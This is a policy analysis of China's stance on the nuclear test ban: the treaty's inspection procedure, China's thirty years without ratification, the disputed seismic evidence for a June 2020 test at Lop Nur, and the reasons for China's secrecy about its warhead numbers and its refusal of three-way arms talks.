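If the treaty were in force, an inspection of a suspected test site in China would go as follows.

1. Stations around the world record a suspicious event and send the data to a centre in Vienna, which filters it and passes it on. The centre does not accuse anyone. Member states decide for themselves whether the event looks like an explosion.
2. A member state that suspects a test may ask China for an explanation, and it may ask the Executive Council for an inspection, with its evidence attached.
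3. The Council votes. China would almost certainly be in the room, because the formula for allotting seats was meant to give likely targets continuous membership. If 30 members vote in favour, the inspection goes ahead.
4. The treaty's secretariat draws up a plan and a mandate, and inspectors reach the site within a week of the request. The state that asked may send up to three observers, though China can object to particular people.
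5. The team starts with the less intrusive methods. Early on it would look for aftershocks and short-lived gases. Craters, underground cavities, rubble and longer-lived argon can wait. The inspectors may fly over the area, while China may insist on managed access at sensitive sites.
6. The inspection can last 60 days, and a majority of the Council can add up to 70 more. Drilling for samples needs a separate vote. A majority can also end the inspection early.
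7. The inspectors report facts. If the case against China were strong, members could suspend its rights, take collective measures or refer a grave case to the United Nations. If the Council found that the request had been frivolous or abusive, the state that made it could have to pay the costs.

No state can use the treaty's inspection procedures yet, because the Executive Council, which would vote on requests, will not exist until the treaty takes effect. In the meantime, a preparatory commission builds and runs the monitoring network and practises inspections. The United States says that China carried out a secret nuclear test in 2020, but no member can demand an inspection to check whether it did.

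China has helped with practical preparations for inspections. At a 1998 seminar in Shanghai, Filarowski (1998), in *Joint US/PRC CTBT OSI Simulation Exercises*, proposed an inspection exercise that Americans and Chinese would work through together on paper. In 2013 China hosted a workshop on inspection in Yangzhou, and it gave two noble gas detectors of its own design to the treaty organisation's large field exercise in 2014, according to China's Foreign Ministry. The gift is consistent with China's position in the talks, where it accepted gas sampling by inspectors but doubted its value in the permanent monitoring network.

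### The condition China asked for

Most arms treaties take effect once a set number of states have ratified. The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states. For the test ban, the United States and several other states were willing to accept a set number that included the five nuclear powers. The United States also suggested that if the treaty was not in force after two years, the states that had ratified could meet and waive the requirement.

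China proposed that the treaty enter into force only after every member of the Conference on Disarmament and every state with a nuclear reactor had ratified it. It objected to the waiver as a kind of political discrimination against the nuclear powers, whose ratification would still have been compulsory. Britain and Russia also insisted on a strict rule, and all three wanted India, Pakistan and Israel among the states required to ratify. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, had warned that any country that insisted on requiring India's ratification did not want the treaty to enter into force.

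The negotiators still included India among the 44 states that must ratify the treaty for it to enter into force. These states took part in the conference's 1996 session and appear on the IAEA's lists of states with power or research reactors, according to *为促进《全面禁核试条约》生效会议（2025 年，纽约）编写的背景文件* (2025), a paper by the CTBTO, the treaty's preparatory organisation. India blocked the text in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, according to *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* by China's Foreign Ministry.

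Johnson calls the entry-into-force rule a trap, and notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably never have taken effect under a similar one, since China and France refused to join it until 1992. China stopped testing sooner than some negotiators had expected. They suspected that it wanted a strict rule so that it could keep testing until the treaty took effect, because Sha had said that China would stop then. But China announced a halt on 29 July 1996, two months before the treaty opened for signature. The rule it pressed for has still let it support the treaty without risking an inspection.

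### Thirty years of support without ratification

China signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature. The government later submitted it to the National People's Congress, the legislature, which has not approved it.

In October 1999 the US Senate voted the treaty down. At about that time, when 26 of the 44 required states had ratified, The Independent reported Sha's promise that China would not test or otherwise violate the treaty before its legislature ratified it. Chinese diplomats kept attending the conferences that signatories hold to speed the treaty's entry into force. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Zhang Yishan, Head of the Chinese Delegation* (2005), Zhang welcomed the growing number of signatures. In the Foreign Ministry's *Uphold International Consensus on Nuclear-Test-Ban, Safeguard International Peace and Security* (2017), the Chinese delegation called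 the treaty one of the pillars of the international system.

By August 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to Gungor's *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban* (2026). Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can take effect had not: the United States, Russia, China, Iran, Israel, Egypt, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The number of these holdouts has halved since 1999, even though Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Late in 2025, Washington and Moscow both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of already testing, which Russia and China deny.

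On 30 July 2026, the day after the thirtieth anniversary of China's halt to nuclear testing, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China had kept its promise throughout. She said it supported the treaty's early entry into force and was pressing ahead with preparations at home to carry it out. The People's Daily account, 崔 (2026), *外交部：中国核力量是慑止核战争不可或缺的力量*, includes no date for ratification and no condition that would bring it about.

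### The stations in China

Those preparations include monitoring stations, which China hosts even though the treaty has not taken effect. China is due to host twelve monitoring facilities, according to CTBTO. In an undated report on the training of Chinese station managers, CTBTO counted ten operational stations producing seismic, infrasound and radioactivity data.

An operational station still needs *certification*, the organisation's formal acceptance that it meets the treaty's standards. Certification has been slow for China's stations. In 2013 the organisation was testing them as a first formal step, and its head attended a ceremony for the new infrasound station at Kunming, in the south-west, as CTBTO reported. Kunming received its certificate in October 2025, during a visit by the organisation's present head, Robert Floyd. He also attended the start of certification for seismic stations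 in Xi'an and Shanghai, according to Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper.

Chinese staff run these stations, with technical support from a national data centre in China, and the organisation in Vienna relies on them to keep sending data. This is a mild form of access because the instruments measure the ground and the air, not the inside of any building, no foreigner has to live beside them, and China receives data from other countries' stations in exchange. The stations at Kunming, Xi'an and Shanghai are also all more than a thousand kilometres from Lop Nur. A host could switch a station off, but its neighbours' instruments would go on recording.

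### Why the delay?

Fear of inspectors dominated the talks, but it is a poor explanation for why China has not ratified the treaty. Even if China ratified tomorrow, inspections could not begin until eight other required states had also ratified. North Korea and India, which are among them, have not signed.

Chinese officials often point to Washington's own failure to ratify. A former Chinese negotiator of the treaty, writing in China Daily (2014), recalled that the United States had driven the talks and put great pressure on China, and suggested that it then failed to follow its own logic. The complaint is fair. It would also be awkward for China to bind itself further before the United States does, since the United States has the larger arsenal and China's own experts had warned in 1993 that a ban would lock in an American lead.

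China completed its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, within days of the United States, so it may have been waiting for Washington then too. But the convention was also about to take effect, and states that had not joined by then risked being excluded from posts and decisions. Johnson credits that risk with helping to persuade the US Senate, and it could have persuaded Beijing as well. The test ban has no such deadline, and states lose nothing by joining late. China does not have to wait for Washington, since Britain, France and Russia all ratified the test ban without it, though Russia later withdrew its ratification.

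China may instead want to keep the option to test. It went on testing until the last months of the talks. In 2016 the UN Security Council considered a resolution that would have legally barred every state from testing, but the sponsors made it non-binding after negotiations with China and Russia, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2018). China may have objected only to the Council making law for everyone, but the change also spared China a binding obligation. On the other hand, China says it has not tested for thirty years, and Zou wrote after the signing that it would keep its weapons safe and reliable without tests. Ratification would also constrain China less than it seems to, because a state can reverse it, as Russia did in 2023. Ratifying would still make a return to testing more embarrassing, which may be reason enough for China's weapons planners to prefer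 leaving the treaty unratified.

The last possible explanation is that senior leaders in Beijing don't care much about the treaty. That might account for a few years' delay, but probably not thirty. A treaty that cannot take effect is easy to leave unratified, and the slow pace at Kunming suggests a government in no hurry. Yet China has worked on detectors, workshops and station certification, all of which take more effort than a vote in a congress that rarely resists the leadership.

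The explanation that China is waiting for the United States to ratify fits the record best, provided it means that China loses nothing by delaying while the United States has not ratified. It does not follow that China would ratify if the United States did. China's wish to keep the option of testing would matter most then, because it would have to choose between that option and its stated support for the treaty, which it has not had to do so far. If the United States instead tested a nuclear weapon and China followed, China's moratorium would look like a policy that had always depended on other countries' restraint. If China did not follow, there would be much less reason to suspect that it has been saving the option to test.

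## Did China secretly test a nuclear weapon at Lop Nur, and why can the evidence not settle it?

The American claim that China broke its testing halt centres on one event, a faint tremor in western China on 22 June 2020. It may have been a nuclear explosion, but nearly all the public evidence comes from one seismic station, and a signal that weak could also have come from a non-nuclear explosion or a small earthquake.

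### From concern to accusation

The United States was suspicious of the Lop Nur test site, in Xinjiang, before the alleged test. In its August 2019 report on arms control compliance, the State Department said that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018". It did not conclude that China had violated the test ban (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

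That wording could cover experiments the treaty allows. The United States conducts *subcritical* experiments in tunnels in Nevada, using ordinary explosives to blow up small quantities of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. If the chain reaction sustains itself and grows, the experiment is *supercritical*, and by the usual reading of the treaty it is a banned nuclear explosion, however small.

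The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by Rodgers and Bermudez for the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the "zero-yield" standard more of a political distinction than a technical one. Senior advisers to the treaty organisation said in a 2019 statement that all signatories share the zero-yield understanding (CTBTO, 2019). The ambiguity would matter for an experiment with a yield just above zero, but Washington now alleges a much larger one.

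On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted "nuclear explosive tests", one of them on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. He also accused the Chinese military of hiding its tests by decoupling them, which he described as "a method to decrease the effectiveness of seismic monitoring", according to StratPost's *U.S. Says China Tested Nuke Week After Galwan Clash*. Liang calls the speech the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test ban.

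DiNanno gave no data. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state with a doctorate in nuclear engineering, supplied some on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, and repeated the case in Geneva six days later. He said the event occurred at 09:18 GMT, had a magnitude of 2.75, and was recorded by PS23, a station in Kazakhstan about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur.

### Beijing's reply

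China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, did not directly address the allegation at first. He complained that the United States was hyping up a "so-called China nuclear threat", according to the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. China denied the allegation on 11 February, when the foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called it "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Shen said much the same in Geneva on 23 February, and added that China had never violated the treaty.

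The countercharge has some basis. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this announcement immediately before he accused China. Under that policy, Washington has a reason to test only if another country is testing. However, Energy Secretary Chris Wright later said that the American tests would not include nuclear explosions, as the Associated Press reported in *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The countercharge could explain why Washington went public when it did, but it does not help establish what happened in June 2020.

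China's seismologists could help with that, because one of the country's own earthquake stations in Xinjiang would probably have recorded the event more clearly than an instrument 720 kilometres away. Lin and Shen offered no such records in the remarks that reporters quoted.

### What the instruments recorded

On the day of DiNanno's speech, Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, said that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test explosion on the date of the alleged test, and that later, more detailed analysis had not changed this (CTBTO, 2026). Eleven days later, after Yeaw had given the minute of the alleged test, Floyd said in a second CTBTO statement that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", but that the data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence.

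The two statements are compatible because a station can detect a signal that is too weak for anyone to identify, though the first sounded more reassuring than it should have. The network is built to identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and Floyd put these events far below that level.

PS23 is very probably the Kazakh station that the treaty's negotiators moved closer to the Chinese border. Without that move, there might be no public evidence to assess. Yeaw complained that China had also refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its own test site in Nevada.

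Even the location of the events is uncertain. The coordinates Floyd gave are roughly 60 kilometres apart, which is far for two events 12 seconds apart if they had a common cause. The gap probably arises because the network cannot locate events this small precisely. Yeaw spoke of a single explosion. That could still account for both events, since ground can collapse or slip after a blast, but small earthquakes also come in pairs.

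### Explosion or earthquake?

An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so it mainly produces compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, producing strong shear waves that shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists therefore treat a high ratio of compressional to shear waves as evidence of an explosion.

The Norwegian foundation NORSAR, which monitors possible nuclear tests, found a small signal at the right minute from the region of Lop Nur. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, which supports Yeaw's claim. But NORSAR added that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially in data from only one high-quality station. An earthquake's shear waves are weak in some directions, and a single station may happen to lie in one of them. An analyst with data from twenty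 stations around the source would notice the unevenness.

The network does much better with larger events. CTBTO reported that more than 25 stations supplied data on two earthquakes of magnitude 4.0 and 4.2 that struck Iran on 5 October 2024, and that its analysts judged both consistent with earlier earthquakes there.

Yeaw is far more confident than NORSAR. According to Landay, in *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, he said there was "very little possibility" that the event was anything but an explosion and that the data were "entirely not consistent with an earthquake". In Geneva he was slightly more cautious and called it a "probable explosion". He also ruled out mining because the signal looked like a single detonation. That argument is reasonable, since mines usually set off many charges a fraction of a second apart, but single blasts also happen on building sites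 and in tunnels.

Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR that he saw no "really strong conclusive evidence" and that a natural event was still possible (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). Yeaw may have information that Dando does not, but he declined to say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings.

Small earthquakes are common in the wider region. *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (Dengler, 2026) maps the earthquakes around Lop Nur in the 1990s alongside the ten Chinese nuclear tests of 1990 to 1996. The treaty organisation catalogued more than 5,000 events between 2003 and 2025 in a larger area that includes Lop Nur. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that this catalogue is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0. Earthquakes normally become about ten times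 as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so the catalogue must omit a great many of magnitude 2.75.

Ivan Kitov, a seismologist, looked for events missing from the official catalogue. The usual software flags a signal when the energy at a station jumps above the background. Kitov instead searched the data for signals shaped like the recordings of 76 known events in the region. He says this method, *waveform cross-correlation*, can lower the detection threshold tenfold. It found 30 events between 21 and 23 June 2020, twelve of them on 22 June. The official catalogue lists only one for those three days.

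Most of the 30 events lay in places already known to be active, and 20 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 GMT, which Kitov takes as a sign of mining and other industry. The alleged test, at 09:18, was also within those hours. But weapons scientists work during the day too, so the timing does little to distinguish a test from a mine blast.

Kitov knew only the date of the alleged test, from news reports, and did not single out any of the 30 as a candidate. His method also works only near a previously recorded event. He took his templates from the catalogue that begins in 2003, seven years after China's last declared test, so none of them came from a known nuclear explosion. Old recordings of Chinese tests would make better templates. Liang cites a 2020 report from the security research centre at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, in which Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin suggested that the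 network could use such templates to detect explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites.

Rodgers and Bermudez searched public earthquake databases and found nothing at Lop Nur that day. The closest event was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away, at 6:38 p.m. local time. This is almost certainly the one event in the official catalogue, which Kitov lists at 10:38 GMT. It came 80 minutes after the alleged test and was much too strong to have been the test. The lack of a recorded event at Lop Nur is weak evidence against the American claim, since the databases would probably have missed a magnitude 2.75 event in this region whatever its cause.

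### How large a bomb?

If the event was an explosion in hard rock, seismologists can estimate its size from its magnitude. A common formula, fitted to Soviet tests at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons).

For a magnitude of 2.75, the logarithm of the yield is (2.75 − 4.45) ÷ 0.75, or about −2.27, which gives a yield of 0.0054 kilotons, a little over 5 tons. By the same formula, a 500-ton explosion would have a magnitude of about 4.2 and shake the ground about 30 times as strongly as this event did.

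The formula comes mostly from explosions hundreds of times larger and may not hold at this size. The calculation also assumes that Yeaw's figure is on the same magnitude scale and that the bomb was in close contact with the rock. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5. Softer or drier rock transmits less of the shock and needs a smaller constant. Using 3.95 instead of 4.45 gives a yield of about 25 tons, which is closer to Dando's estimate of perhaps tens of tons.

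Decoupling raises all these figures. When a bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out and presses less hard on the walls, so they spring back instead of cracking, and much less of the energy leaves as seismic waves. The *decoupling factor* is the true yield divided by the apparent yield. According to Liang, a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences put the highest factor on record at 70, for a cavity in salt, and estimated 20 to 40 for rock. Kitov cites a factor of 5 to 10 for elongated, tunnel-like cavities. Each row of the table multiplies the two estimates above by one of these factors.

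| Where the explosion took place | Decoupling factor | True yield if the signal looks like 5.4 tons | True yield if the signal looks like 25 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| In close contact with the rock | 1 | 5 tons | 25 tons |
| Tunnel-shaped cavity | 5–10 | 27–54 tons | 125–250 tons |
| Round cavity in rock | 20–40 | 110–215 tons | 500–1,000 tons |
| Round cavity in salt | 70 | 380 tons | 1,750 tons |

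DiNanno's "hundreds of tons" is therefore possible only if China built a cavity for the purpose. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 metres for a one-kiloton explosion. The cavity's volume has to grow in proportion to the yield, so 380 tons would need a radius of about 14.5 metres, making the chamber as tall as a nine-storey building. To dig it out of granite, China would have had to remove more than 30,000 tonnes of rock.

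Liang says that China conducted its tests at Lop Nur in granite or other rock, which points to the factor of 20 to 40. Rodgers and Bermudez call the site geologically suited to decoupling because it is built into a salt lake. However, a salty lake bed is not the same as a deep, thick body of salt, such as the Mississippi salt dome where the United States conducted a decoupled test, *Sterling*. Kitov adds that vaporised material can seep to the surface through cracks in hard rock and reveal the test, whereas thick salt would hold it in.

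None of these calculations can show that an explosion was nuclear, because five tons of chemical explosive in close contact with rock would produce the same signal as a nuclear device with a five-ton yield.

### What satellites show

Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nur from 26 March and 25 June 2020, the second taken three days after the alleged test. They saw no significant change. They point out that a test might have left no visible trace, or might have taken place elsewhere on the very large site. The comparison also can't show whether China had dug a cavity before March.

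The New York Times reported in December 2023 that drilling and construction had resumed at Lop Nur, based on images studied by the analyst Renny Babiarz. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told NPR that the site had larger equipment areas, more housing and at least one new tunnel. He takes the American claim seriously partly because it fits this activity. But China would also need tunnels, equipment and housing if it planned only permitted experiments, as the United States does for its own in Nevada.

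### What China could have gained

According to Liang, the National Academies found that tests below 100 tons could help a country check that its weapons are safe and develop simple low-yield bombs. Between 100 tons and a kiloton, a country could also improve its warhead designs and confirm that compact ones work. A barely supercritical test would help little beyond safety checks and some corrections to computer models.

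So the value of the alleged test depends on how much decoupling one assumes. A five-ton explosion would have taught Chinese designers relatively little for the risk. An explosion of several hundred tons would have been more useful, particularly to a country that was enlarging its arsenal and had conducted only 45 tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. But a motive is weak evidence that a test happened, and China has had this one throughout the moratorium.

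Rodgers and Bermudez add two less obvious possibilities. China might have set off a decoupled explosion to learn how to detect other countries' hidden tests, or a safety experiment might have accidentally produced a nuclear yield. Such an accident happened in Nevada in 1957, when an American safety test released the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT.

### What inspectors could have found

Had the test ban treaty been in force in June 2020, the result of an inspection would have depended heavily on speed.

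The best evidence of a nuclear test would have been gas. A nuclear explosion produces radioactive xenon, and its neutrons turn calcium in the surrounding rock into argon-37. Chemical explosions and earthquakes produce neither. Xenon-133 loses half its radioactivity about every five days, and argon-37 every 35 days.

If the United States had asked for an inspection on 29 June, a week after the event, and inspectors had arrived by 6 July, about a sixth of the xenon-133 and three quarters of the argon-37 would still have been there when they arrived. By early September, near the end of a standard 60-day inspection, the xenon would have been undetectable and a little under a quarter of the argon would have been left. On the slower timetable China had wanted, less than 2 per cent of the xenon might have remained when the inspectors arrived.

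The team would also have needed to know where to look. The treaty's protocol limits an inspection to 1,000 square kilometres and to 50 kilometres in any direction, so Floyd's two sets of coordinates would not have fitted into one inspection area. Without better information, the requesting state would have had to choose one of them. It would also have needed 30 votes in the Executive Council, and a faint signal at one station might not have been enough to win them.

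Finding the gases would have come close to proving a nuclear test, but their absence would have been less conclusive, because a small explosion produces little gas and a cavity in thick salt might have kept it in. By the time DiNanno spoke, more than five and a half years after the event, the only traces left to look for were a large cavity, which would not have disappeared, and radioactive debris, which drilling could still bring up. Scientists can estimate the age of such debris from isotopes that decay at different speeds.

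If China did not test, the lack of a treaty in force has hurt it too. Even an imperfect inspection that found nothing would have helped its reputation more than repeated denials, as the search of the *Yinhe* did in 1993.

### Better detection, or a visit

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives and radioactive tracers in a tunnel at the Nevada test site. According to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026), the purpose was to get better at detecting decoupled explosions, and the data will go into the models and software the United States uses to spot nuclear tests. The agency ran similar experiments between 2021 and 2023. Rodgers and Bermudez speculate that these helped American analysts reinterpret the 2020 signal, which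 might explain why DiNanno's claims were so much firmer than those in earlier compliance reports. Such experiments should help with the next suspicious event, though Nevada's volcanic rock differs from the granite at Lop Nur. They cannot change the fact that only one good station recorded the 2020 signal.

Scientific contact with China on this subject has become risky. Youlin Chen, an American seismologist who has studied underground nuclear tests, has been in Chinese detention since November 2024 on spying charges, according to his supporters and Senator Edward Markey, who calls the detention wrongful. Valerio and McCarthy (2026) reported the case in July in *US expert on underground nuclear tests held in China for 18 months*. The arrest came 15 months before DiNanno's speech, so it can't have been a response to the speech, but it will discourage other foreign specialists from discussing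 Lop Nur with Chinese colleagues.

Yet China may be open to some visits. On 6 October 2026, CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* cited unnamed sources describing informal talks about each country opening nuclear sites to the other. One source said China had first raised the idea. The talks covered American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the source said Washington would also be willing to discuss test sites. Reuters could not immediately verify the account (*US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, CNN reports*). Rodgers and Bermudez had already proposed reciprocal visits to Lop Nur, the Nevada site and Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic.

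A guided tour probably wouldn't prove what happened in 2020, because China would choose which tunnels to show. It could still narrow the range of possible yields. That range runs from about 5 tons to more than a kiloton, largely because outsiders don't know what kind of rock or cavity was involved. China has reason to be wary of revealing those details, because Americans gained information from earlier tours of its test tunnels.

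## Why does China keep its warhead numbers secret and refuse three-way talks?

China has never published the size of its nuclear arsenal, and it has refused to negotiate limits on it with the United States and Russia. The two refusals are connected, because negotiators have to start from figures for what each side has. But a government could publish its total and still decline to negotiate, or negotiate for years before publishing anything. China has fairly strong military reasons for secrecy, but they do less to explain why it stays away from the talks.

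### Why a small nuclear power hides its total

A country with few nuclear weapons has to worry about a *first strike*, a surprise attack meant to destroy them all before it can use any. If such an attack would succeed, the weapons deter nobody. The country can build more weapons, bury them in hardened silos or keep them moving, but all of these are expensive. Keeping the attacker unsure whether it has found every weapon is much cheaper. Specialists call this doubt *first-strike uncertainty*.

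Suppose a country has 20 missiles and an attacker has found every one. The attacker fires two warheads at each missile, and each warhead has a 95 per cent chance of destroying its target. Both warheads fail only 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), so the chance of destroying all 20 missiles is about 95 per cent (0.9975²⁰), which might be high enough for a reckless government to attack.

Now suppose the attacker has found the same 20 missiles but doesn't know whether there are more. Its intelligence service guesses there is a 50 per cent chance of no more, a 30 per cent chance of five more and a 20 per cent chance of ten more.

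| Missiles the attacker has not found | Attacker's guess at the odds | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 5 | 30% | 5.05 | 0% |
| 10 | 20% | 10.05 | 0% |
| All cases together | 100% | about 3.6 | about 48% |

The attacker's chance of complete success has halved, even though the country may have no hidden missiles. If the country declared 20 missiles and let inspectors confirm the figure, the chance would go back to 95 per cent. The declaration wouldn't need to give locations, because the attacker already knew where the 20 missiles were and only needed to learn that there were no others.

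A country whose weapons are well hidden loses much less by disclosing how many it has. Britain and France, with fewer than 300 warheads each, published totals for years because each always had a missile submarine at sea that nobody could reliably find. China has missile submarines too, and American officials have said privately that they carry warheads on some patrols, but nobody has confirmed it (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*).

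China's secrecy is also less unusual than it was. In 2021 Britain stopped publishing the size of its arsenal, and in March 2026 President Macron announced that France would do the same, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

### How many warheads does China have?

SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and so do Kristensen and colleagues at the Federation of American Scientists. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Kristensen and Korda also hold positions at SIPRI. Kristensen's team uses satellite images, official statements, footage of military parades and private conversations with officials to work out which missiles, submarines and bombers China has, and then estimates how many warheads it has made for them.

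The Pentagon's annual report of December 2025 put China's stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024, as Breaking Defense (2025) reported. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce that figure from the forces they can see only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. So about a quarter of the estimate could be warheads built for missiles that China has not finished deploying.

The comparison with the other two large arsenals comes from El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*, which uses the Federation's and SIPRI's figures.

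| Country | Warheads in the military stockpile | Warheads deployed on missiles or at bomber bases |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 | about 1,800 |
| United States | about 3,700 | about 1,800 |
| China | about 620 | about 34 |

The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. SIPRI estimates that China added only about 20 in 2025. To reach 1,000 by 2030, China would have to add another 380, or between 76 and 95 a year, which is four or five times the 2025 rate. It could do that if it is waiting to fill its new silos, but Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply extended the growth of 2019 to 2023 in a straight line. Since 2023 the Pentagon has dropped its projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

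American agencies have overestimated China's arsenal before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's count for 2020 was in the low 200s. When China gives no figure, US military planners plan for a high one, and SIPRI notes that some Americans already want to put more US warheads on missiles in response to China's deployments. Secrecy therefore has a drawback that the calculation about first strikes leaves out, which is that China may face a larger US arsenal than if it had disclosed its true number.

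### Does the argument weaken as the arsenal grows?

A larger arsenal weakens the case for secrecy, if one counts the whole stockpile. An attack that destroyed 90 per cent of 20 warheads would leave two, but the same attack would leave 62 of 620 and 100 of 1,000. No sane government would decide to attack because it learned to expect 52 nuclear explosions in return instead of 62. A country with an arsenal this large could publish its total at little risk.

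But China could not use most of its 620 warheads at short notice. Kristensen and colleagues think it stores nearly all of them separately from the missiles that would carry them. They also doubt that President Xi Jinping, who has purged leaders of the missile force, would hand warheads to the military in normal times. If an attacker could destroy the storage sites, the number of warheads China could still use would be closer to the 34 that SIPRI counts as deployed than to 620, and losing 90 per cent of those 34 would leave only three or four. China would then have good reason to hide how many warheads are ready and where the rest are.

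The Pentagon's December 2025 report named three new silo fields, at Yulin, Yumen and Hami, that will hold 320 long-range missiles in all, according to The Washington Times (2025). Satellite images show how many silos there are, but China can still hide which silos hold missiles and which missiles have warheads.

Hiding which silos hold missiles has some value to China while many are empty. An attacker that sends two warheads to each of the 320 silos needs 640, more than a third of all the warheads the United States has deployed. If only 100 silos held missiles and the attacker knew which, it would need 200, so China's secrecy would force it to use 440 more. With 300 silos full, secrecy would force it to use only 40 more. The Pentagon thought in 2025 that China had filled more than 100, while SIPRI says it had loaded "hundreds" by January 2026, so this reason for secrecy may be disappearing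 quickly.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the Pentagon sees China working on "early counterstrike", which means launching missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. Missiles launched in time wouldn't have to survive the attack, so this change would also make China depend less on concealment and more on radar and warning satellites. However, a false alarm could start a war.

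Chinese military researchers worry that artificial intelligence will help the United States find and destroy Chinese missiles, the New York Times reported on 23 November 2026 after reviewing more than 100 Chinese studies. This fear could make Beijing less willing to accept limits, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's French-language summary, *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). The summary adds that the Times investigation does not show that AI can already locate mobile or hidden missiles, and that the investigation includes no official Chinese statement. Still, a government with this fear would want both more missiles and more secrecy, and would be especially reluctant to give a rival precise data that software could combine with satellite images.

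So the argument for secrecy still supports hiding where the warheads are and which are ready to fire, but it no longer does much to justify hiding how many there are.

### The missing plutonium reports

China used to tell the IAEA each year how much civilian plutonium it held, under voluntary guidelines that it and eight other countries agreed to in the late 1990s. It has not reported its separated plutonium, the kind that is ready to be made into fuel or weapons, since 2017.

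The figure would matter because plutonium could limit the size of the arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that China has about 2.9 tonnes of separated plutonium in or available for weapons, and believe this is enough for about 1,000 warheads. That is about 2.9 kilograms each. China would need to produce more plutonium to go well beyond 1,000 warheads.

China is building two fast breeder reactors in Fujian province, called CFR-600s, that could supply plutonium for more warheads. Fast breeder reactors can make more plutonium than they consume, and China is also building plants to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. By one estimate, the two reactors could yield over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At 2.9 kilograms a warhead, that would be enough for about 110 warheads a year, more than China would need to reach the Pentagon's projection.

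China insists that the reactors are for civilian use. This claim has some support, since fast breeders are an inefficient way to make weapons plutonium and other countries have had serious trouble running them. The first CFR-600 began operating at low power in 2023 with uranium fuel from Russia, but at the start of 2026 outsiders still could not tell whether it was supplying electricity.

The military argument for secrecy is weak here, because an annual figure for civilian plutonium would not help anyone find a missile. It would help outsiders judge how fast the arsenal could grow, which China may not want them to know. China could also ease the suspicion by adding the reactors to the list of civilian sites it opens to the IAEA.

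### Six years of refusals

On 22 June 2020 the American envoy Marshall Billingslea met a Russian delegation in Vienna to discuss what should follow New START. China had already declined to attend, but Billingslea had Chinese flags placed in front of empty chairs and posted a photograph. The following month Fu Cong, who led arms control work at China's foreign ministry, said that China would be happy to join at once if the United States cut its nuclear arsenal to China's level, but that he knew it would not.

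China and the United States held two-way talks in November 2023, which Beijing called "consultations". The American side asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for steps to reduce the risk of war, but made little progress, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis by the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. China suspended the consultations in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

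Two months later, China told the United States, France and several other countries that it was about to launch a long-range missile into the Pacific. Japan and the Philippines, which are much nearer, got no notice. China also warned the United States before testing a submarine missile in July 2026. It seems willing to tell Washington about a particular launch while withholding formal talks as a protest over Taiwan. This fits the view Gallagher reported, that Chinese officials want the general relationship settled before they discuss specifics.

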